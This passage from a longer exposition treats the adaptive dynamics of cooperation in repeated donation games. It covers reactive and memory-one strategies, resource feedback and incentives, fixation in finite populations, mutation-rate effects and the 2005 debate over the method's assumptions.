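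Other arcs give very different times. With c/b still at 0.1 and R = 0.63, just inside the region where cooperation always wins, cooperation now rises, but r exceeds the boundary by less than 0.01 in the middle of the arc. Going from 10% to 90% takes 7.4 million generations, and the population spends 94% of them between 25% and 75%. The five-player threshold game had the same kind of slow passage when two singular strategies had just merged. At R = 0.1, close to tit-for-tat, the rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 11,000 generations, because players who copy each other pass each change in behaviour back and forth many times.

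Real populations would not stay exactly on their arcs, because each successful mutant also moves the population a little toward or away from tit-for-tat. The path at R = 0.95 consists of about 100 replacements, and with steps of 0.01 these sideways movements typically add up to about 0.1 by the end. With c/b = 0.1, some populations would therefore cross the critical radius of 0.9 and stop at an equalizer with a few percent cooperation instead of none. The prediction for R = 0.63 is more fragile, since a single mutation can move the population past the critical radius of 0.636 and onto an arc where cooperation stops short of 50%. The path at R = 0.1 is only about 11 steps long, so a smooth curve describes it poorly.

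### A resource that grows and shrinks with cooperation

So far b and c have been fixed. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, let the payoffs depend on a shared resource n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). In their donation game, the benefit rises from b₀ to b₁ as the resource recovers. The resource grows when p + q is above 1, meaning cooperation is above 50%, and shrinks when p + q is below 1.

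In their equations, too, p and q change in the ratio q to 1 − p, so the population still moves on a circle around tit-for-tat, and the resource can only change its speed or reverse its direction. Without further incentives, the defecting stretch now ends at p = c/b₀, with the resource gone, and the cooperating stretch ends at q = 1 − c/b₁, with the resource full. Both endpoints are always available. Mandal and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model of one-shot games, in which the resource never recovered completely. In the repeated game, there are always some starting strategies near tit-for-tat from which it does recover completely.

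They then add an outside institution that pays a reward to anyone who cooperates with a defector and fines anyone who defects against a cooperator. As long as both amounts are smaller than c, their conditions put the ends of the two stretches at

p = (c − reward)/(b₀ − fine) on the defecting edge,

q = 1 − (c − fine)/(b₁ − reward) on the cooperating edge.

The incentives may differ between the depleted and the full state. With b₀ = 2, b₁ = 2.2 and c = 1, we get:

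| Incentive | Defecting stretch, p from 0 to | Cooperating stretch, q from 0 to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Reward of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Fine of 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

A reward makes both defection and cooperation less secure. Among defectors, it offsets part of the cost for a mutant that tries cooperating. Among cooperators, it compensates a mutant that defects, because the mutant has usually gone back to cooperating by the time the co-player retaliates. A fine makes both more secure. It deters defection among cooperators, but among defectors it
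penalises a mutant that tries cooperating, because the mutant is often defecting again by the time the co-player reciprocates. The most useful combination would therefore be a reward while the resource is depleted and a fine while it is full. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the reward in the depleted state must exceed c to ensure that no starting strategy leads to complete depletion.

Large incentives can also remove the endpoint. The simulations used the same b₀, b₁ and c, with a fine of 1.6 in the depleted state and incentives of 0.5 in the full state. The populations settled if the depleted-state reward was above 1.6, but the strategies and the resource kept oscillating if it was below 1.6. Since each population's distance from tit-for-tat stays constant, populations that start at different distances must follow different cycles.

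Without incentives, the population moves at a speed proportional to |br − c|, so the effect of a shrinking resource on speed depends on the sign of r. If r is negative, the loss of benefit slows the decline, because defectors gain less from the extra help they receive. On the arc with R = 0.95 and c = 0.1, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 reduces the speed at 50% cooperation by 39%. If r is positive but below c/b, lowering b speeds up the decline, because it reduces the return on cooperating.

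Mandal and colleagues use a parameter ε for how fast the resource changes relative to the strategies. They set it to 1/2 and report that its value makes no qualitative difference. Their equations leave out k, so their unit of time is 1/k, or 200,000 generations in the example population. With ε = 1/2, the resource therefore takes hundreds of thousands of generations to recover, which is hard to reconcile with the fisheries and irrigation systems they have in mind.

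Making the resource respond faster would not change the possible endpoints, but it could change which one a population reaches. Suppose b₀ = 2, b₁ = 2.2 and c = 1, without incentives, and a population starts at p = 1 and q = 0.52 with only 1% of the resource left. Full cooperation is stable at this q once the resource is above 42%. With ε = 1/2, the resource would need at least eight units of time to recover to 42%, but cooperation drops below 50% in just under two. The resource then shrinks again and the population goes on to full defection. If the resource responded a hundred times faster, it would pass 42% in less than a tenth of a unit, before cooperation had fallen much, and the population would return to full cooperation.

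## Longer conditional strategies: many endpoints, and a clock that is easy to distort

Unlike a reactive strategy, which ignores the player's own last move, a memory-one strategy depends on both players' last moves. It therefore needs four probabilities of cooperating: pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD. The first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the co-player's. In this notation, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and "always defect" is (0, 0, 0, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the co-player cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it is (1, 0, 0, 1).

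LaPorte and colleagues derived the adaptive dynamics of these strategies in the repeated donation game, which earlier researchers had mostly studied by simulation. The two extra probabilities allow many more endpoints. They also make the equations so long that they can tempt researchers into simplifications that change the predicted speed of evolution.

### From four probabilities to a payoff

Each round ends in CC, CD, DC or DD, and that outcome determines the probability of each outcome in the next round, so the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain. Suppose both players use (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9), an error-prone version of win-stay, lose-shift. After CC or DD, both cooperate in the next round with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After CD or DC, the probability is 0.01. Whatever happens in the first round, the long-run shares are 66.6% for CC, 9% each for CD and DC, and 15.4% for DD. Each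 player therefore cooperates 75.6% of the time and earns 0.756(b − c).

A mutant's payoff among residents comes from the same calculation, with the mutant's strategy for one player and the resident's for the other. The selection gradient has one component for each of the four probabilities. Each component is the share of rounds with the corresponding outcome, multiplied by the player's gain from cooperating instead of defecting after it, including all later effects. Selection therefore acts weakly on responses to rare outcomes.

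For the error-prone players above, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, the gradient is 0.317 for pCC, 0.073 for pDD and −0.061 for both pCD and pDC. The population evolves toward exact win-stay, lose-shift, and pCC changes fastest. With k = 0.000005, as in the earlier examples, pCC reaches 1 after about 35,000 generations.

### Resisting neighbours is easier than resisting everyone

When pCC is 1, two players who have both cooperated will always cooperate again. Selection then no longer acts on the other three probabilities, because the outcomes they apply to no longer occur. Whether the population stays at such a strategy depends on how mutants with pCC slightly below 1 fare.

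Such a mutant occasionally defects without provocation, then follows almost the same rules as the residents until the pair returns to mutual cooperation. It saves c each time it defects and loses b each time the resident defects. Against win-stay, lose-shift, an unprovoked defection is followed by one round of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. The mutant has saved 2c and lost b, so residents resist it if c/b is below one half. LaPorte and colleagues give the corresponding condition for any values of pCD, pDC and pDD.

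To resist every memory-one mutant, a fully cooperative strategy must satisfy two stricter conditions:

(1 − pCD)/pDD ≥ c/(b − c) and (1 − pCD)/pDC ≥ c/b.

The strategy (1, 0.92, 0.5, 0.9) shows the difference. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, each unprovoked defection by a similar mutant leads to an average of 1.96 defections by the mutant and 0.235 by the resident. The mutant saves 0.196 and loses 0.235, so it can't invade. But a mutant that always defects receives help in 91.8% of rounds and earns 0.918, more than the residents' 0.9.

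The similar mutant does worse because it goes back to cooperating. If it cooperates while the resident is retaliating, the resident defects again half the time, since pDC is 0.5. An unconditional defector always defects while the resident is retaliating, and after mutual defection the resident cooperates with probability 0.9.

More strategies can therefore maintain cooperation when mutants resemble their parents than when any mutant can appear. The test covers only selection, so neutral drift can still change pCD, pDC and pDD until the residents no longer punish defection enough.

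### Where the paths end

To see where populations go, LaPorte and colleagues started each of the four probabilities at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. They followed the path from each of the 6,561 resulting combinations, with c/b = 0.1.

| Where the path ended | Starting points | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation (pCC = 1) | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection (pDD = 0) | 1,375 | 21% |
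| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2,964 | 45% |
| An equalizer inside the range | 387 | 6% |

They stopped every path as soon as one probability reached 0 or 1. This makes no difference at full cooperation and full defection, because selection no longer acts on the other three probabilities there. Elsewhere on the boundary, those probabilities can usually keep evolving. In Paul's two-trait model, a population that reaches the edge goes on evolving in the other trait. Some reactive strategies do the same, reaching p = 0 and then moving along that edge to "always defect". The 45% in the table are therefore places where the calculation stopped, and some of these populations might go on to full cooperation or full defection.

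The percentages also depend on an arbitrary grid of starting points, so they are not probabilities in nature. The grid gives each point equal weight and leaves out all strategies with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. An evenly spaced grid of log-odds would give different shares, and so would a different cost. To forecast outcomes, we would need to know which strategies real populations start with.

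### Cooperation can change direction

Some memory-one players respond only to the number of players who cooperated in the previous round. These counting strategies have pCD = pDC, so three probabilities of cooperating describe them: q₂ after two cooperators, q₁ after one and q₀ after none. Win-stay, lose-shift is a counting strategy, but tit-for-tat is not.

LaPorte and colleagues proved that, in any repeated game with two players and two actions, a population of counting strategies keeps pCD equal to pDC as it evolves. Nearby strategies, for which pCD and pDC differ slightly, evolve toward the counting strategies only when pCC + pDD is greater than pCD + pDC. Otherwise the difference grows.

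The equalizers among counting strategies form a straight line,

(q₂, q₁, q₀) = (t + e, t, t − e), with e = c/(b + c).

Each act of cooperation, by either player, raises a resident's probability of cooperating in the next round by e. The resident also responds to its own increased cooperation, so each unit of extra cooperation by the mutant raises the resident's long-run cooperation by c/b. The mutant therefore gains b × c/b = c, which equals the cost of its extra cooperation. Parts of this line attract nearby populations and other parts repel them, in some cases along a spiral. Of 729 counting strategies on the grid, 170 led to an equalizer, 190 to full cooperation, 140 to full defection and 229 to other parts of the boundary.

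Among reactive strategies, cooperation either rises or falls all the way to the endpoint. Counting strategies allow more complicated histories, as these four examples with c/b = 0.1 show:

| Starting strategy (q₂, q₁, q₀) | What happens to cooperation |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.8) | Falls steadily from 100% to zero |
| (0.6833, 0.85, 0) | Rises steadily from zero to 100% |
| (0.6, 0.5, 0) | Rises, falls, then rises to 100% |
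| (0.6667, 0.75, 0) | Rises, oscillates, then settles at an intermediate level |

The second and fourth populations start fairly close together but end at different levels. In the third, an observer who saw only the temporary fall could mistake it for the start of a decline to full defection. Whether cooperation is currently rising or falling therefore no longer predicts the endpoint.

These histories also complicate transit time. If cooperation passes the same level several times, the time until it first reaches 75% differs from the total time it spends between 25% and 75%. We can't calculate either time from the level of cooperation alone. We have to follow all the probabilities along the path, because populations with the same level of cooperation can have different strategies and evolve at different speeds.

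### Paths that come in pairs

The symmetry between the two halves of a reactive path takes a more general form here. Replacing (pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) with (1 − pDD, 1 − pDC, 1 − pCD, 1 − pCC) and running time backward turns any path a population can follow into one that a population can also follow. This is because reversing the sign of every payoff, adding b − c and swapping the names of the two actions gives the original donation game. Reversing the signs reverses evolution, and adding a constant has no effect on it.

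A decline from 90% to 75% cooperation on one path therefore takes exactly as long as a decline from 25% to 10% on its partner path. With memory-one strategies, the partner is usually a different path, so the two halves of a single decline can take different amounts of time.

The symmetry reverses time, which turns endpoints into starting points, so full cooperation and full defection need not be equally common endpoints. The grid can therefore have 1,835 paths to one and 1,375 to the other. Except in borderline cases, a strategy on the boundary with full cooperation resists similar mutants exactly when its mirror image with full defection does not.

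### The same path on a different clock

LaPorte and colleagues simplify the equations for the four probabilities by multiplying them by their common denominator. This denominator is positive everywhere inside the range, so the populations follow the same paths to the same endpoints. But its size depends on the strategy, so the multiplication changes the populations' speed by different factors at different strategies.

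The denominator is 1 for any strategy that ignores the previous round, and also for the error-prone win-stay, lose-shift described above. For an error-prone tit-for-tat, (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), it is only 0.0093. The effect on pCC is large, again with b = 1 and c = 0.1:

| Resident strategy | True speed of pCC | Speed after multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Error-prone win-stay, lose-shift | 0.317k | 0.317k |
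| Error-prone tit-for-tat | 0.486k | 0.0045k |

In the simplified equations, pCC rises 70 times more slowly near tit-for-tat than near win-stay, lose-shift, but in true time it rises 1.5 times faster near tit-for-tat. To recover the true duration of a path, we multiply each short interval of the new time by the denominator at that point and add up the results.

A second distortion comes from the number of probabilities used to describe a strategy. When four probabilities describe a counting strategy, pCD and pDC mutate separately. When three describe it, a mutation in q₁ changes both responses at once and has twice the effect on payoff, so q₁ evolves twice as fast as pCD and pDC do in the four-probability description. The other two components keep the same speed, so the choice of description changes the path of evolution as well as its speed.

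The effect on cooperation is easiest to calculate in a population where everyone cooperates with probability 0.5, whatever happened before. Nobody responds to anyone else, so the only reward for defecting is c. Suppose each probability in the description mutates independently with the same rate factor k:

| Description of the strategy | Number of probabilities | Initial speed of decline |
|---|---|---|
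| Unconditional | 1 | kc |
| Reactive | 2 | kc/2 |
| Counting | 3 | 3kc/8 |
| Memory-one | 4 | kc/4 |
| Two rounds of memory | 16 | kc/16 |
| Three rounds of memory | 64 | kc/64 |

All six populations behave identically at the start and play the same game. Cooperation declines more slowly when more probabilities describe a strategy, because each mutation affects behaviour in fewer rounds. As with the choice of trait for noisy learners, the number of probabilities is an assumption about what mutations do. If one mutation shifted all 64 probabilities by the same amount, the speed would be kc again.

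A comparison of durations must therefore specify the variances and covariances of the mutational steps. *The evolution of carrying capacity in constrained and expanding tumour cell populations* (2014) writes the canonical equation for several traits as

dx/dt = ½ μN C g(x),

where g(x) is the list of selection gradients and C is the covariance matrix, a table of the variances and covariances. *Polymorphic evolution sequence and evolutionary branching* (2008) gives a theorem that leads to an equation of this form as mutations become small. For counting strategies, halving the variance of q₁ makes the description with three probabilities agree with the one with four.

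LaPorte and colleagues leave out the population size, the mutation probability and the covariance matrix because they study paths and endpoints. Before comparing durations, we have to restore these factors and undo any multiplication by the denominator. Restoring unequal variances or covariances can also change the path a population takes and thus the endpoint it reaches.

### More rounds of memory

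A strategy that remembers N rounds needs 4^N probabilities. In a 2024 paper, Balabanova and colleagues showed that the forward and backward paths still come in pairs. They also proved that the denominator remains positive for any N, so the same simplification is available, though it can again distort the timing.

The larger equations are easier to understand if a player's payoff is split into two parts: the average of the two players' payoffs, and half the difference between them. Selection on the first part pushes the population toward higher average payoffs, with a strength proportional to b − c. Selection on the second part favours players who earn more than their co-players, with a strength proportional to b + c.

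For reactive strategies, the two parts push the population in opposite directions around the same circle. They balance where p − q = c/b, which gives another explanation of the familiar boundary. When b is slightly larger than c, the second part dominates, and counting strategies evolve to the boundary of their range without cycling, except possibly near one edge, where the proof does not apply.

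### Taking turns

In many exchanges, one player acts before the other. A vampire bat that feeds a starving group member, for example, may receive help only on a later night. In *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026) studied games in which one player moves first in each round and the other sees that move before responding. In these games, the pairing of forward and backward paths still holds for any length of memory.

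With one round of memory, the alternating game has two constants of motion:

(1 − pCC)² + pDC² and (1 − pCD)² + pDD².

The pair (pCC, pDC) moves on a circle around (1, 0), and so does the pair (pCD, pDD). A player with both pairs at (1, 0) would repeat its last move forever. The circles arise because the co-player's reply depends on its own last move and on the player's new one, but not on the player's earlier move. The gain from cooperating is therefore the same after CC as after DC, so pCC and pDC differ only in how often selection acts on them.

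The two constants hold for any payoffs and reduce the problem from four dimensions to two. Balabanova and colleagues found numerically that none of the resting points inside the range attracts populations from all sides. When players move simultaneously, however, some counting strategies spiral in toward an equalizer. Taking turns can remove intermediate resting points even when costs and benefits stay the same.

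### When a strategy can't change by small steps

Some strategies have no continuous trait that could change gradually. For example, a player either can or cannot respond to the number of the current round. In *Evolutionary parsimony*, André proposes a rule for such cases. Among the mutants that earn more against the residents than the residents earn against each other, the one that requires the smallest genetic change always appears first. It replaces the residents, and the process repeats with the new residents.

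The rule excludes many of the equilibria that game theory allows. For example, in a repeated game, a strategy of cooperating only in certain rounds and stopping if anyone departs from the pattern can be stable once everyone uses it. But a mutant that uses this strategy must respond to both the partner's behaviour and the round number. A simpler mutant that ignores the round number does just as well against non-cooperators and, by assumption, appears first. In a model where one player invests in a partner who may reciprocate, André finds that when cooperation depends on reciprocity, the only possible outcomes are no cooperation and full cooperation. The rule does not determine which one evolves.

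André acknowledges that the smallest mutation is only the most likely to arise first. The size of its payoff advantage matters too. Suppose a simple mutation arises 100 times as often as a complex one, but the complex mutant has ten times the advantage and is therefore ten times as likely to survive. The complex mutant is then the first to succeed about 9% of the time. The canonical equation includes both factors, whereas André's rule uses only the size of the genetic change. It therefore predicts the order of replacements but not how long they take, because that would require the actual mutation rates.

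The rule also leaves out neutral mutations. These are common in the repeated games described here, although André regards them as an unlikely special case in biology.

It would not greatly reduce the number of endpoints in the memory-one model either. Memory-one strategies cannot respond to the round number, and their many cooperative endpoints differ only in the values of the same three probabilities.

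Larger mutations can lead to very different results, but population size and mutation rate also matter. In Nowak's simulations, a mutant could differ from its parent in every response, and its probabilities were often close to 0 or 1. With 1,000 individuals and about ten mutants per generation, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tested. With 100 individuals and one mutant every 100 generations, payoffs stayed low in many of the same games.

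## Finite populations: when the absorbing strategy is not the end

According to the canonical equation, a population that reaches full defection in the one-shot donation game stays there, because every nearby mutant earns less than the residents. In a finite population, births and deaths are chance events, so a mutant that earns slightly less than the residents sometimes still replaces them. A finite population can therefore leave full defection, though this may take a very long time.

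### The chance of taking over

The fixation probability is the chance that the descendants of a single mutant eventually make up the whole population. For a neutral mutant it is 1/N, because each of the N individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone alive in the distant future. For a mutant whose growth rate exceeds the residents' by a small amount δ, it is approximately

ρ(δ) = δ/(1 − exp(−Nδ)).

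This formula is for the Moran process, in which a random individual dies whenever one is born, so N stays constant. When Nδ is large, the probability is close to δ, the survival chance that Dieckmann and Law used. When δ is negative, the probability is small but not zero.

With a cost of 0.1, a mutant that cooperates 0.01 less than the rest of the population has an advantage of 0.001, and one that cooperates 0.01 more has a disadvantage of the same size. In a population of 10,000, the less cooperative mutant takes over with probability 0.1% and the more cooperative one with probability 0.000005%. In a population of 100, the probabilities are 1.05% and 0.95%, so selection hardly matters for any single mutant.

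The difference between the two probabilities, ρ(δ) − ρ(−δ), is exactly δ for any N. Away from the edges, the canonical equation therefore still gives the average speed of evolution, even in a small population where many successful mutants are harmful. But individual populations stray further from the average. Their long-run behaviour depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is exp(Nδ).

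### How a population divides its time

Suppose we follow one population for so long that its starting point no longer matters, and record the share of time it spends near each level of cooperation x. Call this long-run density p(x). If it balances the traffic between every two levels x and y, it will not change. Mutations from x to y are as common as mutations from y to x, so the balance requires

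p(x) ρ(−c(y − x)) = p(y) ρ(c(y − x)).

Dividing one fixation probability by the other gives p(y)/p(x) = exp(−Nc(y − x)). The density is therefore proportional to exp(−Ncx), and average cooperation is

1/(Nc) − 1/(exp(Nc) − 1).

| Nc | Average cooperation | Time below 0.25 | Time from 0.25 to 0.75 | Time above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 35% | 48% | 17% |
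| 3 | 0.28 | 56% | 39% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 92% | 8% | 0.05% |

The population of 10,000 used in earlier examples has Nc = 1,000 when c is 0.1, so its average cooperation is only 0.001. For practical purposes, evolution in such a population ends at full defection.

The mutation probability and the size of mutations have cancelled out, because raising either one speeds up the climbs and the declines by the same factor. With N = 100, b = 0.2, c = 0.1, a mutation probability of 0.00001 and steps of 0.01, cooperation falls from 0.5 to zero in about 100 million generations, and the first climb back to 0.5 takes nearly 3 billion on average. Doubling the mutation probability halves both times and leaves the shares in the table unchanged.

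The result holds only if population size is constant and mutations are equally likely in both directions and rare enough for each contest to end before the next begins. Selection must also be weak, meaning that payoffs are small compared with the baseline birth rate. Under stronger selection, the benefit also matters, because a mutant never receives help from itself, and the exponent becomes roughly Nc + b. With Nc = 1 and b = 0.9, average cooperation would be 0.35 instead of 0.42. If mutants that overshoot zero become full defectors, mutations must also be tiny, because larger steps would add to the time spent at exactly zero cooperation.

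The result also depends on which trait evolves. For the noisy learners described earlier, the trait is sensitivity, and the same argument gives a density over sensitivity proportional to exp(−Ncy), where y is cooperation. As sensitivity grows, y approaches zero and the density levels off at a constant. Since sensitivity has no upper limit, the density's integral is infinite and no long-run distribution exists. The share of time that learners spend near full defection approaches 100%, however small the population.

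### Cycles in the repeated game

A population can leave full defection more easily when the game is repeated, because reciprocators help each other once there are several of them. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes the result as cycles of cooperation and defection, and the relative lengths of the two phases determine how much cooperation we are likely to observe.

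Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, designed a process to measure those lengths. All members of a finite population use the same reactive strategy. The model draws a mutant strategy from anywhere in the strategy space and calculates its fixation probability. The mutant replaces the resident strategy with that probability; otherwise, the resident strategy stays. Repeating this many times gives a long-run distribution over the whole space. Unlike adaptive dynamics, the process is stochastic and uses a finite population and large mutations.

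Imhof and Nowak then removed particular strategies to see how each had affected the outcome. Tit-for-tat weakly promoted the emergence of cooperation, while "always cooperate" strongly promoted the emergence of defection.

A calculation with three strategies shows how this can happen. Players always defect, always cooperate, or use the generous tit-for-tat (1, 0.1), which forgives one defection in ten. The parameters are b = 1, c = 0.1 and N = 100, and the birth rate is the exponential of payoff. Among defectors, one or two generous players have a disadvantage, but three or more have an advantage. A single generous player takes over with probability 6.1%, six times the neutral value, so generous players can displace defectors without tit-for-tat spreading first.

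Defectors have about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of displacing the generous players directly. But "always cooperate" is neutral among generous players and replaces them with probability 1%. A defector then takes over from the unconditional cooperators with probability 10%. Without "always cooperate", cooperation would in effect last forever.

If the three kinds of mutant are equally common and very rare, the population divides its time as follows:

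| Population size | Always defect | Generous tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 81% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 19% | 0.002% |

As population size increases, cooperation at first lasts longer, because neutral replacement becomes less likely. But the number of generous players needed to gain an advantage also grows, to more than 1,200 in a population of 100,000, and that many rarely arise by chance. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) proved in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that, for these three strategies, the population spends virtually all its time at "always defect" as N grows, whatever the cost and the level of generosity. Stricter reciprocators would need fewer players to gain an advantage, so tit-for-tat may be a more important catalyst in very large populations.

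When all reactive strategies are allowed, the long-run distribution peaks on the same two stretches of edge where adaptive dynamics ends in full defection or full cooperation. LaPorte and Nowak obtained an exact formula for their process, in which challengers are random and a few take over regardless of payoff. If one in 10,000 challengers takes over this way, average cooperation exceeds 50% when c/b is below 0.225. In simulations of Imhof and Nowak's process, generous tit-for-tat was the most common strategy when c/b was below about a quarter.

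If we allow only strategies with p above q, the cooperative region, where r = p − q exceeds c/b, fills half the space when c/b = 0.293. Cooperation and defection are then equally common, however often challengers succeed by luck. As lucky takeovers become rarer, average cooperation approaches 100% if c/b is below 0.293 and zero if it is above. Adaptive dynamics can't predict how a population divides its time between the cooperative region and the rest, because it allows no crossing between them.

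### When stability carries over

Finite size also affects games where cooperation settles at an intermediate level. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) studies snowdrift games in which groups of n players form at random. In a finite population of size N, a stable strategy should resist invasion, and a mutant's chance of taking over the population (fixation) should be below 1/N.

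The singular strategy itself moves slightly. It solves

B′(nx)(N − n)/(N − 1) = C′(x),

so the stable level of 0.6 in the earlier two-player example falls to 0.585 when N is 100 and to 0.40 when N is 10. If the whole population plays in one group, investment disappears, because whoever invests least always has the highest payoff.

Molina and Earn proved that for any population size, however large, some smooth games have a singular strategy that resists invasion but not fixation, even by mutants that are almost identical to the residents. Two-player games in a large population show how. Suppose mutants differ from the singular strategy by s and make up a share ε of the population. Their payoff advantage is approximately

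½[(1 + 2ε)B″ − C″]s².

With B″ = 1 and C″ = 1.2, mutants have a disadvantage of 0.1s² when rare, break even at 10% of the population, and have an advantage of 0.9s² when they make up nearly all of it. In the simple birth–death processes that Molina and Earn use, the sign of the mutants' advantage at about a third of the population determines whether selection favours fixation. Here the advantage is positive, so selection favours fixation.

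This example is less troubling when evolution proceeds by small steps. The slope of the selection gradient is positive (2B″ − C″ = 0.8), so nearby populations evolve away from the singular strategy, and a population would not normally be there. The same is true of every game that meets the condition in Molina and Earn's proof.

If returns diminish (B″ < 0), mutants facing a strategy that attracts evolution do worse relative to residents as they spread, so one that resists invasion also resists fixation. If returns accelerate (B″ > 0), a strategy attracts evolution only if C″ exceeds 2B″. If C″ also exceeds 3B″, mutants do worse than residents at every share, and the strategy is safe under any reasonable selection process. If C″ is between 2B″ and 3B″, mutants do worse when rare but better when common, and the outcome can depend on the exact rule that turns payoffs into births and deaths.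 Molina and Earn found games in which this dependence persists however large the population is.

### How rare is rare enough?

The long-run distributions for these populations are derived by assuming that each population almost always consists of one type. In many games, a mutation probability well below 1/(N ln N) ensures this. *How small are small mutation rates?*, a 2012 paper by Bin Wu and colleagues, showed that this bound is sufficient for two-strategy games unless each strategy is the best reply to the other. The two strategies then coexist, and the mutation probability must be below exp(−N)/√N. For N = 100, the first bound is about 0.002 and the second is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, too low for any real organism to meet.

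Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, found the same difficulty in the Hawk–Dove game, a snowdrift game in which players contest a resource. Hawks fight and Doves give way, and the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the resource. Both actions earn the same at one frequency of Hawk actions. If two competing strategies both play Hawk less often than this, or both play it more often, one of them disappears in a time proportional to N. If one plays Hawk less often and the other more often, the mixture lasts for a time that grows exponentially with N. New mutants will normally arrive long before it ends, so evolution is no longer a series of complete replacements.

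A larger population does not remove the effects of chance here. Suppose the equal-payoff frequency is one half, and the population starts with equal numbers of pure Hawks, pure Doves and mixed players, who choose each action half the time. Nunn and colleagues' formula gives the mixed players a 51% chance of taking over, however large N is. Otherwise they die out and leave a mixture of Hawks and Doves. A mixed mutant arising later in this mixture takes over with probability about 1.7/N, not much above the neutral value of 1/N.

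Nunn and colleagues also found that if all strategies are on the Dove side of the equal-payoff frequency, such populations settle within about 1/√N of it. If pure Hawks are also present, selection on the remaining players stays weak compared with drift even when N is large, and these players can stray much further from that frequency.

### More mutation, more cooperation

The outcome of the repeated donation game can also change when mutations are not rare. Earlier work, including *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016), often assumed rare mutations because this makes computations far faster. Tkadlec and colleagues instead simulated populations of 100 and 200 players with a range of mutation rates. In each generation, every player tried a random reactive strategy with probability u. Otherwise, the player compared payoffs with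 another player and was more likely to copy the better strategy.

At very low u, little cooperation evolved when c/b was above one half. As u increased, average cooperation rose to nearly 100%, fell almost to zero, then rose to 50% at u = 1, where every choice is random. For populations of 100, the best mutation rates were between 0.01 and 0.03 for reactive strategies and between 0.03 and 0.05 for memory-one strategies, all at least five times the bound of 0.002. According to Tkadlec and colleagues, experiments suggest that people also try new strategies far more often than the rare-mutation approximation allows.

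To find the cause, they used three strategies: defectors, generous players and unconditional cooperators, with c/b = 0.7. When u was 0.004 or less, almost everyone defected almost all the time. When u was between about 0.025 and 0.063, most players were generous and cooperation was around 90%.

Frequent mutation keeps supplying a population of defectors with generous players, who therefore reach the necessary number more often. It also keeps a few defectors among the generous players. These defectors lower the payoff of unconditional cooperators more than that of generous players, so selection opposes what would otherwise be neutral drift toward "always cooperate". When the strategy set contained only defectors and generous players, cooperation no longer rose and fell.

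### How long each state lasts

Nowak (2026) measured cycle lengths directly. His memory-one populations played a donation game with c/b = 0.95, and each run lasted 100 million generations. He used the thresholds described earlier to separate the cooperative, intermediate and defective states.

When mutations were rare, populations of 1,000 stayed in the defective state for an average of about 80,000 generations, and populations of 100 for about 270,000. These stays shortened to a few hundred generations when the mutation probability was near 0.005, because mutants that could reciprocate appeared much more often. The stays lengthened again at even higher mutation rates.

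Cooperative stays responded differently in small and large populations:

| Population size | Effect of more mutation on cooperative stays | Peak at intermediate mutation rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | They become steadily shorter | None |
| 500 | They shorten, then nearly recover | 15,000 generations, near 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | They shorten, then grow to 2.5 times their low-mutation length | 50,000 generations, near 0.0003 |

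For N = 1,000, the peak occurs at only about twice the bound 1/(N ln N), so treating mutations as rare can be misleading even when the mutation rate slightly exceeds the bound. Nowak attributes the longer stays to diversity, which slows the drift toward excessive leniency. If mutation is too frequent, it overwhelms selection and cooperation collapses.

Except at high mutation rates, most stays at intermediate levels of cooperation lasted tens to a few hundred generations. In the small-mutation examples, populations spent hundreds of thousands of generations or more between 75% and 25% cooperation. Much of this difference comes from the large mutations in Nowak's model, which let a population go from defection to cooperation without evolving through the strategies in between.

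Selection strength also matters. With 1,000 players and selection ten times stronger than in the measured stays, the population was in the cooperative state more than 90% of the time for mutation probabilities between 0.0003 and 0.04. Much stronger selection narrowed this range by making defecting populations harder to leave. When c/b was 0.99, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500 but reached 91% in a population of 100,000. This is consistent with the collapse in the three-strategy table, which assumes that mutations remain rare however large the population is.

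The simulations relax the assumptions of rare and small mutations together, so they do not show what frequent small mutations would do. They were also biased toward responses close to 0 or 1, and far fewer games reached the maximum payoff without this bias. Nowak cites two earlier comparisons in which cooperation was harder to achieve when mutants resembled their parents more closely. Frequent mutation may therefore help cooperation less when each mutation is small.

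### The 2005 debate

Population geneticists had questioned the assumptions of adaptive dynamics long before these simulations. In their 2005 review, *20 Questions on Adaptive Dynamics*, David Waxman and Sergey Gavrilets accepted the method as a set of useful approximations but stressed that its conclusions are valid only under certain restrictions. These restrictions matter in finite populations because drift always outweighs selection close enough to an interior singular strategy.

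Defenders can reply that every tractable theory has such restrictions, and that these can be checked. If we know N, the selection gradient and the typical mutational step, we can calculate where drift outweighs selection. This reply works well for the donation game, where the long-run distribution covers both regimes, but less well for games in which mixtures persist.

Nick Barton and Jitka Polechová responded to the review with *The limitations of adaptive dynamics as a model of evolution*. A central difficulty is that sexual populations already vary in many genes, so selection can act on all of that variation at once, without new mutations having to arise one after another.

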